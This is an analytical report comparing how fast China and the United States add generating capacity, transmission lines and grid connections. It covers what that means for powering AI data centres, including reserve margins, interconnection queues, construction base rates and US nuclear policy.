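China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025. It has built more since 2021 than the United States has in its history, according to Bloomberg's *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026). American companies added 53 GW in 2025, according to *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) by the Energy Information Administration, the U.S. government's energy statistics office.

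The ten-to-one ratio is based on totals that treat batteries and small solar installations differently. The American total includes 15 GW of batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it, and excludes about 6 GW of small solar installations, mostly on roofs, which Electrek (2026) reports separately. The Chinese total includes rooftop solar and excludes 62 GW of new batteries. If both totals include rooftop solar and exclude batteries, they are 543 GW for China and 44 GW for the United States, a ratio of about twelve to one.

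Multiplying each technology's nameplate capacity by its capacity factor converts these figures to average output. The average Chinese solar plant produced the equivalent of 1,088 full-power hours in 2025, according to China Lianhe Credit Rating's *2026年电力行业分析* (2026). That is a capacity factor of 12.4% over the year's 8,760 hours, so 315 GW of new solar yields about 39 GW. The same source gives 1,979 hours for wind, 4,147 for coal and gas, 3,367 for hydro and 7,809 for nuclear. The American column below uses typical capacity factors of 24% for solar farms, 17% for rooftop solar, 34% for wind and 60% for efficient gas plants.

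| Added in 2025 | China, nameplate (GW) | China, steady (GW) | US, nameplate (GW) | US, steady (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 | 39 | 34 | 8 |
| Wind | 119 | 27 | about 5.5 | 2 |
| Coal and gas | 91 | 43 | about 5 | 3 |
| Hydro and nuclear | 18 | 8 | almost none | 0 |
| Total | 543 | 117 | 44 | 13 |
| Batteries, not in total | 62 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

The Chinese solar and wind figures are official and come from pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). The coal and gas figure is net of closures and is calculated from Mysteel's *NEA* (2026), which reports total thermal capacity of 1,539 GW, up 6.3%. Hydro and nuclear are the remainder, and part of the hydro is pumped storage, which generates no net electricity. The American wind and gas figures are also partly inferred from EIA's totals.

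The conversion cuts the gap from about 500 GW to about 104 GW, but China still added nine times as much as the United States. The ratio falls only a little because American additions were also mostly solar, although American solar farms produce about twice as much per gigawatt as Chinese ones.

Coal capacity is the hardest to convert into steady output. CREA and GEM, two research groups that track Chinese power plants, reported that China opened a record amount of coal capacity in 2025 while coal plants' output fell by 1%, so the new plants mostly ran in place of older ones. China's additions could supply about 74 GW of steady output without any coal or gas, and about 158 GW if the new thermal plants ran 92% of the time, the share of time Chinese coal units were available in 2025. Actual generation grew by only 56 GW because demand grew no more than that. The rest of the new output replaced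 coal power that China could still produce if it had to.

The China Electricity Council expected about 400 GW of new capacity in 2026 to provide only about 100 GW of effective capacity at peak times, roughly equal to that year's growth in peak demand (Liao 2026, *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告*).

### Additions in 2026 and forecasts to 2030

China added power capacity more slowly in 2026. It added 160 GW in the first half, according to Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026). Total capacity reached 4,160 GW at the end of October, about 270 GW more than at the start of the year (Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦* (2026)). Most of the slowdown was in solar, which grew by about 130 GW in the first ten months, compared with 315 GW in all of 2025. Developers had hurried to connect solar and wind farms before the government stopped guaranteeing them a fixed price in 2025.

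American developers planned to add 86 GW in 2026, which would be a record. About 43 GW of that is solar, 24 GW batteries, 12 GW wind and 6 GW gas. Developers usually finish less than they plan. For 2025 they planned 63 GW and built 53 GW. Batteries, however, are close to schedule. Voltgrid News' *EIA* (2026) reports that the American battery fleet reached 55.7 GW in September, after adding 18.2 GW in twelve months. If both countries meet their 2026 figures, China will add about six and a half times as much generating capacity as the United States.

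Forecasts of how much China will add by 2030 differ by more than a factor of two. The research firm BloombergNEF projects more than 3,400 GW over five years, almost six times as much as in the United States. That would be 680 GW a year, well above the record set in 2025, and it looks too high unless China recovers quickly from the 2026 slowdown. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's plan for 2026 to 2030 is to add another 1,500 GW, or 300 GW a year. China has often beaten such targets, so something like the present 400 GW a year is a reasonable middle estimate. BloombergNEF's projection for the United States, close to 600 GW over five years, also looks high, since it requires nearly 120 GW a year and developers planned 86 GW for 2026.

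The mix of new power plants in the United States is shifting towards gas. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026) finds that planned gas plants would now produce about as much electricity as planned solar and wind farms. Developers cancelled only 2.9% of planned fossil capacity in 2025, compared with 4.7% of clean capacity, but a shortage of gas turbines could delay the remaining gas plants.

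### How much spare power does China have?

A grid's reserve margin is the capacity it has beyond its peak demand, as a share of that peak. David Fishman, a consultant in Shanghai who specialises in Chinese electricity, told Fortune that China's national reserve margin had never fallen below 80 to 100%, while American grids typically run with 15%. Roytburg (2025), in *AI experts return from China stunned*, took this to mean that China always has at least twice the capacity it needs.

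China's reserve margin, roughly estimated from firm capacity, is far closer to the American 15% than to Fishman's 80%. China had 3,890 GW of nameplate capacity at the end of 2025 and a record summer peak of 1,508 GW. That is a margin of 158%, well above Fishman's figure, but nearly half of the capacity was wind and solar, and little of it is firm. A rough estimate that counts 85 to 92% of coal and gas capacity, 93% of nuclear, half to 70% of hydro, 5 to 10% of wind and no solar gives 1,620 to 1,850 GW of firm capacity, or a margin of 8 to 23%. Batteries would raise the margin by a few points.

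The shortages of 2021 and 2022 confirm that the nameplate margin is misleading. In 2021 China had about 2,400 GW of plants, twice its peak demand of about 1,200 GW, as Fishman described, yet around twenty provinces rationed electricity that autumn. Coal prices had risen sharply while the government capped what generators could charge, so many coal plants lost money on every unit and cut output. In August 2022 a drought halved hydropower output in Sichuan, which gets most of its electricity from dams, and the province shut factories for more than a week. Murtaugh (2025), in *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US*, dates the current construction boom to those two years.

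Goldman Sachs makes a more careful claim, based on effective capacity. It forecast that China would have about 400 GW to spare by 2030, while all the world's data centres would need 120 GW. *America Could Lose AI Race Against China Due To Power Crunch* (Cingari, 2025) adds that the 400 GW would be 25% of China's summer peak, which implies a peak of about 1,600 GW in 2030. The Chinese council forecast a peak of 1,570 to 1,630 GW for 2026, so China may reach that level four years earlier than these figures imply.

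If peak demand grows 4% a year from 2025, it will reach about 1,840 GW in 2030. Firm capacity would have to grow faster than demand to leave 400 GW spare, and the council expected it only to keep pace in 2026. Firm capacity could grow faster, since China had 291 GW of coal plants permitted or under construction at the end of 2025, according to CREA's *Built to peak*, and is adding batteries quickly. If it only keeps pace with demand, spare capacity in 2030 will be about what it is now, somewhere between 100 and 350 GW.

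Data centres could not use all of that either, because every grid needs spare capacity for breakdowns and heatwaves. Goldman considers a grid critically tight when its margin falls to 15%. Subtracting 15% of China's 1,600 GW peak from the 400 GW leaves 160 GW. In the United States, Goldman puts the margin at 19% and the peak is about 760 GW, so the same calculation leaves about 30 GW. Eight of the thirteen US regional grids have nothing left.

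Even the reduced Chinese figure is much larger than Chinese data centres need. *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues) forecasts that they will grow by 28 GW from the 32 GW at the end of 2025, and use 289 TWh in 2030. The highest forecast, 479 TWh from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, is less than the growth in China's generation in 2025 alone. Fishman and Goldman overstate the slack, but China as a whole is very unlikely to run short of electricity for AI this decade. Shortages in particular places or at particular hours are more likely.

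### Ultra-high-voltage lines

China's wind, sunshine, coal and rivers are mostly in the west and north, while its big cities and factories are in the east and south. Fishman told CKGSB, a Beijing business school, that the most attractive resources of every kind are too far from where the power is needed. To move power over these distances, China builds ultra-high-voltage lines, which carry alternating current at 1,000 kilovolts (kV) or direct current at 800 kV or more.

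Transmission lines lose less power as heat at higher voltages. A line that carries power *P* at voltage *V* needs a current of *P/V*, and a wire of resistance *R* turns *(P/V)² × R* of the power into heat. Doubling the voltage therefore cuts this loss to a quarter. Direct current avoids some further losses, but it needs an expensive converter station at each end, so it is economical only on long routes.

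China's central government first lists a route in a five-year plan, with the provinces at each end. A state-owned grid company, usually State Grid, which serves most of the country, then designs the line, settles the route with provincial governments and applies to the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency. After approval, the company divides the route into sections and hires many crews to work on them at once. It owns and operates the finished line and recovers the cost through a charge that the government sets. The company doesn't need utilities in different regions to agree to share the cost, a requirement that has stopped many American lines.

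| Direct-current line | Length (km) | Capacity (GW) | Cost (billion yuan) | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hami–Zhengzhou, 800 kV | 2,192 | 8 | 23.4 | May 2012 – January 2014 |
| Changji–Guquan, 1,100 kV | 3,293 | 12 | 40.7 | January 2016 – September 2019 |
| Hami–Chongqing, 800 kV | 2,260 | 8 | 28.6 | August 2023 – June 2025 |

All three lines start in Xinjiang, in the far west. The Hami–Chongqing line cost about $4 billion and took 22 months to build. The five-year plan of March 2021 listed the route only as one to study, so planning added more than two years, and the whole process took a little over four.

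China finished 47,529 km of new transmission lines of 220 kV and above in 2025, about 13,800 km more than in 2024 (Ding, Sun and Yang, 2026, *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%*). Most were ordinary regional lines. Investment in direct-current lines rose by 26% to 60 billion yuan, under a tenth of the 640 billion yuan that China spent on its grid. Provinces now send each other about a fifth of the electricity the country uses.

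China's 51 long-distance direct-current systems carried about 52% of the energy they could have carried in 2025, up three percentage points from 2024. A line running at half capacity costs twice as much per unit of electricity delivered as a full one, so the low construction cost makes delivered power look cheaper than it is.

### Why some Chinese power goes to waste

China curtailed, or left unused, 6.6% of its potential solar output in the first half of 2025, up from 3.9% a year earlier, according to Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*. In Tibet, curtailment reached 34% for solar and 30% for wind. If the national solar rate held all year, China wasted about 80 TWh of solar power, an average of 9 GW. A data centre could use very little of that directly, because most of it comes around midday in remote places. Batteries can move some of it into the evening, but those China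 added in 2025 store only enough to run for about three hours at full power.

China's government has also tried to move electricity demand closer to the supply. Its "East Data, West Compute" programme, launched in 2021, encourages companies to put data centres in western regions and serve eastern customers over fibre-optic cables. Building and running a data centre costs 50 to 70% as much in the west as in the east, according to *The Race to Power AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the state-run Beijing Review. Many western data centres have nonetheless found few customers, and some use as little as 20% of their capacity, according to sources cited by Reuters. Connections to the east proved too slow for services that must respond in real time.

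Slow connections matter much less for training runs, which can take place thousands of kilometres from users. The empty halls are therefore evidence of poor planning, and perhaps unsuitable chips, rather than a physical obstacle to training in the west.

Fishman told Bloomberg that connecting a new data centre to the grid is "a non-issue in China". But Caixin Global (2026) reports that Chinese companies can build a data centre in eight months, while the substation that feeds it takes three to five years. It also reports that AI data centres change their power draw within milliseconds, and that a cluster of gigawatt-scale sites could produce swings of more than 100 MW, enough to worry grid operators. Both accounts could be right, since a planned national hub with a substation already in place may have no problem, while a company that picks its own site could wait as long as an American one.

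Officials are trying to shorten that wait by letting wind and solar farms supply a customer through private wires. Rules from May 2025 require that the customer use at least 60% of the project's output and that this power meet at least 30% of the customer's demand, rising to 35% by 2030. The Carnegie Endowment points out that the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 adopts the same mechanism for computing centres and presents them as a new source of demand for surplus renewable power. A customer under these rules can still need the public grid for most of its electricity, and coal provides about 70% of the electricity Chinese data centres use today.

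### The American interconnection queue

In most of the United States private developers build power plants, and a regional grid operator has to let them connect. The operator first checks that a new plant won't overload any line or transformer. It normally takes applications in the order they arrive, and the line of applicants is the interconnection queue. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) describes the steps:

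1. The developer applies for a connection at a particular place, pays a deposit and, on many grids, proves that it has the land.
2. The operator simulates the grid at peak demand with the new plant added, and estimates the cost of any upgrades. This is the system impact study.
3. The developer decides whether to pay. Almost 40% of the withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point.
4. If the developer goes on, the operator works out how to connect the plant physically and gives a second price.
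5. The two sign an interconnection agreement, and the local utility builds the upgrades.

The median new plant waited less than 20 months to connect in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Developers who signed connection agreements in 2023 had waited a median of 34 months to do so, which suggests that the paperwork takes longer than the construction that follows.

Developers have withdrawn 72% of all connection requests made since 2000, and these withdrawals delay other projects in the queue. Suppose a wind farm at the front of the queue would require a new transformer. When the operator studies the next ten projects, it assumes that the transformer will exist. If the wind farm drops out, nobody pays for the transformer, and the operator may have to redo the ten studies. After a restudy, one 242 MW wind project's share of upgrade costs rose from $33.5 million to $99 million, even though the project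 was already running. Developers can't predict what a connection will cost or when they will get it, so they apply at several sites to improve their chances. The extra applications make the queue longer and connection costs and dates even harder to predict.

That figure is also why the size of the backlog is a poor measure of blocked power. Projects with almost twice the country's installed capacity were waiting for a connection at the end of 2024, but most would never have opened under any system. The length of the wait is better evidence, because it affects serious projects too.

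Grid operators have begun to study projects in groups, so that one project's withdrawal affects the others less and neighbouring projects split the cost of shared upgrades. The backlog has still grown. Texas does better with a rule called connect and manage, which lets a plant connect before the upgrades are finished if it accepts that the operator may cut its output when lines are full. Other grids offer this option too, but developers choose the slower route for 87% of requested capacity there because only fully connected plants can earn payments for being available at peak times. China in effect works more like Texas. Its grid companies connected 434 GW of wind and solar in 2025 and curtailed output when the grid was overloaded.

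Data centres wait in a separate queue for large customers. In October 2025, data centres in the Texas queue had requested 143.5 GW, more than the state grid's record demand of 85.9 GW. Many of these requests are as speculative as those for power plants. A later section covers several ways that companies that can't wait avoid the queue.

### American lines and transformers

Some upgrades require long new lines, which take much longer to complete than the wait in the queue. The SunZia line carries up to 3 GW of wind power over 885 km from New Mexico to Arizona. Its developers applied to cross federal land in 2008. The government approved a route in 2015, but the developers had to change it, and the government approved the new one in May 2023. Construction started that September. The wind farm that the line serves was due to begin commercial operation in 2026, about eighteen years after the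 application and less than three years after construction started.

Chinese crews built the Hami–Chongqing line, two and a half times as long, in 22 months. But most of the gap between four years and eighteen comes from the years before construction, when American landowners, conservation groups, federal agencies and state regulators can each delay a route. The regional grid operator approved the 164 km Cardinal–Hickory Creek line between Iowa and Wisconsin in 2011. Opponents sued over a stretch of roughly a mile through a wildlife refuge, and the line did not come fully into service until September 2024.

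The consultancy Grid Strategies counted only about 520 km of new American lines at 345 kV or more in 2024. China's total of 47,529 km includes lines at much lower voltages, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

The United States also has a shortage of transformers, which its permit system did not cause. Transformers raise the voltage at a power plant for transmission and lower it again near the customer, so a data centre needs them whether or not it needs a new line. Manufacturers build the large ones to order from a special steel that only one American company makes. Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in mid-2025 at 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a generator. It also expected imports to meet about 80% of American demand for large power transformers that year. Waiting times for critical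 grid equipment have doubled in three years, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by Yew and Wen. The United States buys some of this equipment from China, so a trade dispute could lengthen the wait.

### Lines in France and South Korea

The same agency estimates that a transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. Two French projects fit that range. RTE, the national grid company, built the 163 km Cotentin–Maine line to carry power from the Flamanville 3 reactor. Public consultation began in 2005, the government approved the line in 2010, and it entered service in 2013, more than a decade before the reactor did. A 65 km link to Spain, put underground because of local opposition to pylons in the Pyrenees, took seven years from the two governments' agreement in 2008 to its opening in 2015. It cost about €700 million.

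South Korea, which built reactors in under five years in the 1990s, now builds transmission lines more slowly than the United States. In 2003 Kepco, the state-controlled utility, began work on a 44.6 km, 345 kV line between Bukdangjin and Sintangjeong, south of Seoul. Kepco planned to finish it in 2012, but it opened in April 2025, after residents and local governments along the route had fought it for most of that time. A direct-current line of about 230 km from the east coast towards Seoul was due in 2019, but Kepco was still building it in 2025, after the city of Hanam had refused a permit for the converter station at the line's western end. Meanwhile, coal and nuclear plants on the east coast have had to generate less than they could, because the existing lines can't carry all their power to the capital.

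## Do construction records measure a lasting national ability?

South Korea built reactors faster than the United States did, but it builds transmission lines more slowly, so no single ranking of countries fits both kinds of project. A slow record can come from low state capacity, but it can also come from weak demand, the kind of project or a workforce that has since retired, and in those cases it is a poor guide to construction speed in 2030. People who draw conclusions about AI from construction records usually assume that one ranking fits all projects, and they treat a country's record as a sign of state capacity that would carry over to whatever data centres need next.

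### Did American supply stall because demand did?

American electricity output barely grew for two decades while China's multiplied. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) attributes the slow American growth to flat demand rather than an inability to build. If builders had failed to keep up with rising demand, electricity would have become more expensive, but its price after inflation has stayed about level for twenty years.

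Older growth figures fit this account. American electricity demand grew an average of 7.3% a year in the 1960s and 2.9% a year in the 1980s, according to EIA's *Most electric generating capacity additions in the last decade were natural gas-fired* (2011). Electricity output grew 2.4% a year from 1992 to 2003, according to EIA's *Slower Growth for U.S. Electricity Generation in 2003* (2004), and about 0.6% a year from 2003 to 2025.

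Demand also accounts for much of the present gap with China. The plants China added in 2025 could supply nine times as much steady output as those the United States added, but China's generation grew four times as much that year. Relative to that growth, China added a little over twice as much as the United States. China's new plants could supply about twice the output needed to cover the year's growth, while the American ones could supply about as much as needed.

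The price evidence is weaker than it looks. Many American utilities charge regulated rates based on their average costs, so a shortage of new plants can take years to raise customers' bills. Shale drilling also made gas much cheaper, which could have hidden rising construction costs. Developers were waiting longer and longer to connect new plants to the grid, so some wanted to build and couldn't.

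A better test is how suppliers have responded since demand picked up, which Epoch AI dates to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Solar and battery developers responded quickly, and 2025 was the biggest year for new American capacity since 2002. Gas developers have been slower. They opened hardly any new capacity in 2024, according to EIA's *Electric generators plan more natural gas-fired capacity after few additions in 2024* (2025). In mid-2025 they planned to open 18.7 GW of combined-cycle plants, the efficient type that uses waste heat to drive a second turbine, by 2028, but had started building only 4.3 GW.

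Some of that delay is normal. Epoch AI estimates that a large combined-cycle plant takes 36 to 48 months from order to operation, so a utility that ordered one in early 2023 would open it in 2026 or 2027. Flat demand is a good explanation for low American totals before 2023, but it doesn't show how fast supply can rise now, which so far differs by technology.

### The gas boom and Texas

Epoch AI thinks 100 GW of AI demand by 2030 would mean growth of 2 to 3% a year, a rate it says the United States has not seen since roughly the 1980s. But EIA's figure of 2.4% for 1992 to 2003 suggests a more recent precedent, and American companies responded to that growth with a building boom.

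In the 1990s several states opened electricity generation to independent companies, which favoured gas plants because they were cheap and quick to build. The table *Electricity-Only Plant Net Summer Capability* shows that oil and gas capacity grew, after closures, by 36 GW in 2001, 46 GW in 2002, 38 GW in 2003 and 16 GW in 2004. Nearly all of this growth was gas. American companies added 58 GW in 2002 and 48 GW in 2003 across all technologies.

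Relative to the size of its grid, the United States added firm capacity slightly faster in 2002 than China is adding it now. Epoch AI says grid planners count on about 80% of a gas plant's capacity at peak times. At that rate, the 58 GW of gas plants the United States added in 2002 provided about 46 GW of firm capacity, or 12 GW for every 1,000 TWh the country generated. China's power industry association expected China to add about 100 GW of effective capacity in 2026, or a little over 9 GW per 1,000 TWh.

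The boom ended because developers built too much. Supply grew by almost 7% in 2002 and demand by 2.8%, according to FMLink's *Power plant construction hits record year despite utility financial problems* (2003), and prices fell in many regions. Developers cancelled or put on hold more than 175 GW of projects that year, according to Modern Power Systems' *Plant construction hits record levels*. Combined-cycle plants intended to run 50 to 70% of the time ran about 34% of the time in 2003, and the country added only 12 to 21 GW a year from 2005 to 2010, according to EIA's *Recent mix of electric generating capacity additions more diverse* (2011).

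Texas is the nearest equivalent today. EIA reported that developers there planned about 17 GW of solar farms and 12.9 GW of batteries for 2026, a third of all the capacity planned in the country. The state overtook California in large-scale solar in 2025 (Gearino, 2026, *Texas Seizes the Solar Crown From California*) and had the largest rise in generation of any state in the first half of 2026 (Gearino, 2026, *These States Are Leading the Electricity Generation Boom*). Texas has sun and cheap land, but so do neighbouring states. It also has a grid almost entirely within its own borders and the rule that lets plants connect before grid upgrades are finished. Texan developers use the same equipment suppliers and lenders as everyone else, so part of the slowness of American construction must come from local rules.

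### Overruns depend on the kind of project

A large dataset on cost overruns supports the same conclusion. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the final cost of 11,011 projects worldwide with the estimate at the final decision to build, after adjusting for inflation. The schedule figures below come from a smaller, earlier dataset in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for a Canadian inquiry into a dam.

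| Kind of project | Projects in cost data | Average cost overrun | Share over budget by more than 50% | Average schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farms | 41 | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Transmission lines | 50 | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| Wind farms | 84 | 12% | 7% | 22% |
| Coal, oil and gas plants | 136 | 18% | 15% | 36% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% | 44% |
| Nuclear plants | 196 | 120% | 55% | 65% |

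Flyvbjerg and his co-authors attribute the ranking to modularity. A solar farm is thousands of copies of one factory-made panel, so a mistake in one part of the site doesn't spread, and crews repeat the same task until they are good at it. A nuclear plant, by contrast, is mostly made to order.

Their statistical test of this theory is partly circular. They had no measure of modularity, so they labelled the four kinds of project with the smallest overruns as modular and then found that those four had smaller overruns. The ranking of projects by overrun does not depend on the theory. A separate data set from Boston University puts the average overrun at 102.5% for nuclear plants and 5.2% for wind farms, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk* (2025). The figures for projects between these two are less stable. The average for coal, oil and gas plants was 31%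 in the 2019 report and 18% in the 2026 paper.

A project with a small cost overrun may still have taken many years. The cost data start at the final decision to build, so they leave out the years of permits and lawsuits before it. For American transmission lines, that earlier stage is harder than construction. The SunZia line took less than three years to build, after fifteen years of applications and changes of route.

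Vogtle is therefore a poor guide to how reliably American companies will finish gas plants and solar farms. Nuclear construction goes badly in most countries, and its record exaggerates the trouble other power projects are likely to have.

### Countries lose the ability to build

American and French companies once built reactors in about five to seven years, but their latest took ten years in the United States and seventeen in France. The French delay fits the idea that ability decays without use, since EDF started Flamanville 3 after a gap of well over a decade. That idea explains only part of the American delay. American build times tripled during the 1970s, when utilities were building more reactors than ever, so changing rules and designs caused the first slowdown. The thirty-year break then left Vogtle's builders without experienced crews or suppliers.

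Japan's record is out of date in the same way. According to Pielke, its 58 reactors took about 48 months to build on average, less than American or French ones. But the last one started construction in 2004, and most of the managers and welders responsible for that average have probably left the industry. Forecasting 48 months for a new Japanese reactor would mean assuming that the skill had survived without practice.

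The ability to build gas plants has also decayed, in this case in the turbine factories. American developers are again ordering many turbines, and manufacturers can't yet supply them. Siemens plans to raise its annual turbine output from 17 GW in 2024 to more than 30 GW by 2028, and GE Vernova, its American competitor, aims for 24 GW by then, according to Epoch AI. American buyers provided about 20% of Siemens' revenue and 40% of GE Vernova's. If they got the same shares of the turbines, they would receive about 16 GW from the two companies in 2028, roughly a third of the 46 GW of gas plants that American developers installed in 2002. They could get more by outbidding buyers elsewhere, and other manufacturers would add some, but the United States still can't repeat its 2002 additions on demand.

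China's ability could fade too if the orders stopped. With 37 reactors under construction, that is unlikely to affect any forecast for this decade.

### What American nuclear policy has produced since 2025

If construction ability decays, forecasts also depend on how fast it recovers. In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear energy, which set goals of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030 and raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 GW to 400 GW by 2050. If the first of these reactors open in 2035, companies would have to add about 20 GW, or eighteen AP1000 reactors, each year through 2050. China, which builds more reactors than any other country, started building nine in 2025.

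Licensing has sped up most. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agreed to review a four-reactor, 320 MW plant in Texas, designed by X-energy, in 18 months. Such a review normally takes about 36 months, according to Utility Dive. The NRC finished the environmental part in under a year by using a shorter form of review, according to POWER Magazine's *NRC Clears Long Mott's Environmental Review on a Faster Path*. *Is nuclear finally moving faster?* (Young, 2026) reports that X-energy had its permit by November 2026, but that costs are still high and some other projects are in trouble. The chemical company Dow, which would use the plant's power, said it did not expect to make a final decision on building it before 2028, so the faster review may not deliver electricity any sooner.

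In March 2026, the commission also issued its first permit for a commercial reactor that isn't cooled by ordinary water, to TerraPower. Two commercial projects broke ground in April, according to Canary Media's *X-energy gets federal environmental approval for Texas nuclear reactors*. International counts list a reactor as under construction from first concrete, which comes after breaking ground.

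Large reactors are further from producing power. In June 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) offered $17.5 billion in loans to buy slow-to-make parts for ten AP1000 reactors at five sites. The offer depends on technical, legal and financial conditions, and Westinghouse has only letters of intent from seven possible partners. Officials expect construction to begin by 2030 and the reactors to produce power in the mid-2030s (McDermott and Daly, 2026, *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans*).

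Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticises the nuclear industry, pointed out that none of these projects had a construction contract. He put their total cost at up to $200 billion, Construction Dive reported. That is about $18,000 per kW, more than Vogtle cost, so it assumes no improvement on Vogtle's cost. Even at half that price, the loans would cover less than a fifth of the total. Ten firm orders would also matter to suppliers, which need orders for five to ten identical reactors before they will invest, according to a department estimate cited by Pielke.

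Other plans are at an earlier stage. A developer has proposed six AP1000s in Kentucky (Patel 2026, *The Nuclear Company Proposes 6.6-GW AP1000 Nuclear Campus in Kentucky*). The American and South Korean governments have discussed building up to eight reactors in the United States (Saunders and Poneman 2026, *Can America Build Enough Nuclear Reactors?*).

The new policy can add power this decade only at plants that already exist. Utilities can raise the output of a working reactor, usually by replacing pumps and turbines, and the government wants 5 GW of these uprates by 2029. Constellation, the largest American nuclear operator, has a conditional offer of a loan of up to $5 billion for projects that include 1.1 GW of uprates at eight plants, according to *DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan* (Patel, 2026). The utility Southern Company plans another 345 MW, according to the Department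 of Energy's *One Year After Executive Orders* (2026). The two companies' uprates and the two restarts that Microsoft and Google have contracted total about 3 GW. Palisades in Michigan, which a federal loan is helping to reopen, would add a little more. China's nuclear capacity should grow by about 27 GW by the end of 2030.

Eighteen months is too short to judge a nuclear revival. The regulator has become faster, but nobody will know whether American builders have also become faster until they have spent several years building a large reactor.

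### The case for a general ability

China takes a little over half as long as the United States to build a reactor, and under a quarter as long to get a long transmission line from first plans to operation. It also leads in solar, wind and coal. The strongest argument that state capacity is real and general rests on four advantages that apply to all of these.

- Planners approve plants and lines before demand arrives, so that a new factory or data centre can often use capacity that already exists.
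- State-owned companies do most of the building and can absorb losses that would bankrupt a private developer.
- State banks lend to them at 3 to 4%.
- Land belongs to the state or to village collectives, and officials can take it for public projects. An American transmission line can need the approval of 1,700 landowners, according to Epoch AI.

China's second advantage is that it keeps building power plants when it already has more than it needs. The United States also built far ahead of demand during its gas boom, but when prices fell, private investors stopped building for years. Chinese companies have kept opening coal plants that they don't yet need, which wastes money but leaves spare capacity for AI.

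Flyvbjerg and colleagues call China's skill at scaling up one of the greatest innovations in history. They cite its lead in batteries and electric cars and its share of world production, which is over 80% for solar panels and over 60% for wind turbines. But their cost data compare types of projects, not countries, so they don't test this claim.

The same four advantages have not always been enough. China had most of them in 2021 and still had power shortages. South Korea's state-controlled utility needed 22 years to complete one short transmission line because local opponents could block it. Even in China, nuclear capacity grows far more slowly than solar and wind. Construction speed depends on both the country and the kind of project, so a forecast needs to account for both.

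### Choosing a base rate

A forecast of power supply should start from a base rate, meaning the typical result of similar past projects. Those projects should be of the same kind, in the same country, and from roughly the last five years. Their results already reflect advantages such as cheap loans and easy access to land, so adding a bonus for state capacity would count those advantages twice. If a country hasn't recently finished any projects of that kind, the worldwide average for such projects is a better starting point than the country's record on other kinds. Older booms are useful only as an upper limit, and only if suppliers could support another boom.

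The nuclear record applies only to years in which new reactors could supply the power. Reactors that China starts in 2027 could do so in 2032 or later, and new US reactors in the mid-2030s at the earliest. Before then, forecasters can count the reactors already under construction, the restarts and the uprates individually.

Recent construction suggests that the United States will add 40 to 50 GW of steady output from 2027 to 2029, before closures, for data centres and all other users. American companies added plants worth about 13 GW of steady output in 2025, and they will add about 16 GW in 2026 if they finish the same share of their plans as they did in 2025. The estimate assumes that they continue at that pace, though gas orders could raise the total towards the end of the period. A forecast based on Vogtle's record would be almost zero, while one based on the 2002 record would be 27 GW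 a year from gas alone, if the plants ran 60% of the time.

The rule can also lower a forecast for China. Its solar additions fell sharply in 2026, after the rush to qualify for guaranteed prices ended. The 2026 pace reflects the new pricing rules, so it should get more weight than the record year before it.

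## How quickly can American data centres get power?

Even if American companies add 40 to 50 GW of steady output from 2027 to 2029, a developer needs some of it at its own site. The time to power is the time between choosing a site and having the electricity to run it. The fastest developer got its first power in under a year, while others face waits of up to seven years. Most of the difference comes from whether a developer waits for the local utility or builds a power plant beside the data centre.

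### From land purchase to full load

A company that wants a site with 1 GW of total facility power, enough for 710 to 830 MW of computers, first needs land and local permission. QTS, a data centre developer, unveiled its project in Fayetteville, Georgia, in August 2022 and paid $154 million for 615 acres, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025). Land clearing began eight months later, in April 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*.

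The halls take longer to build. At New Carlisle, the first ones were running about 16 months after clearing began, and the site reached 1 GW nine months later. Stargate Abilene in Texas also took 16 months to get its first hall running, then another 13 to reach 1 GW, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. If acquiring the land takes eight months, a company needs 33 to 37 months to get 1 GW of halls running, regardless of the power source.

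To get power from the grid, a data centre company asks the local utility for a connection. The utility studies whether its system can carry the load, sets a price for upgrades, orders the equipment and builds a substation. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) estimates the wait at 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the region. Newkirk and colleagues lacked good data on large customers and used the waits of power plants seeking grid connections instead, so the true figures could be higher or lower. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, the wait can reach seven years, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

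A developer can save time by choosing a site that already has a grid connection. Abilene had a 200 MW substation, which could power the first two buildings while crews built a 1 GW one.

To generate power from gas on site, a company orders turbines, gets a permit for the plant, connects it to a gas pipeline and installs the machines. A small simple-cycle turbine, which burns gas to spin a generator and lets the hot exhaust escape, takes 18 to 24 months from order to operation. A large combined-cycle plant takes 36 to 48 months.

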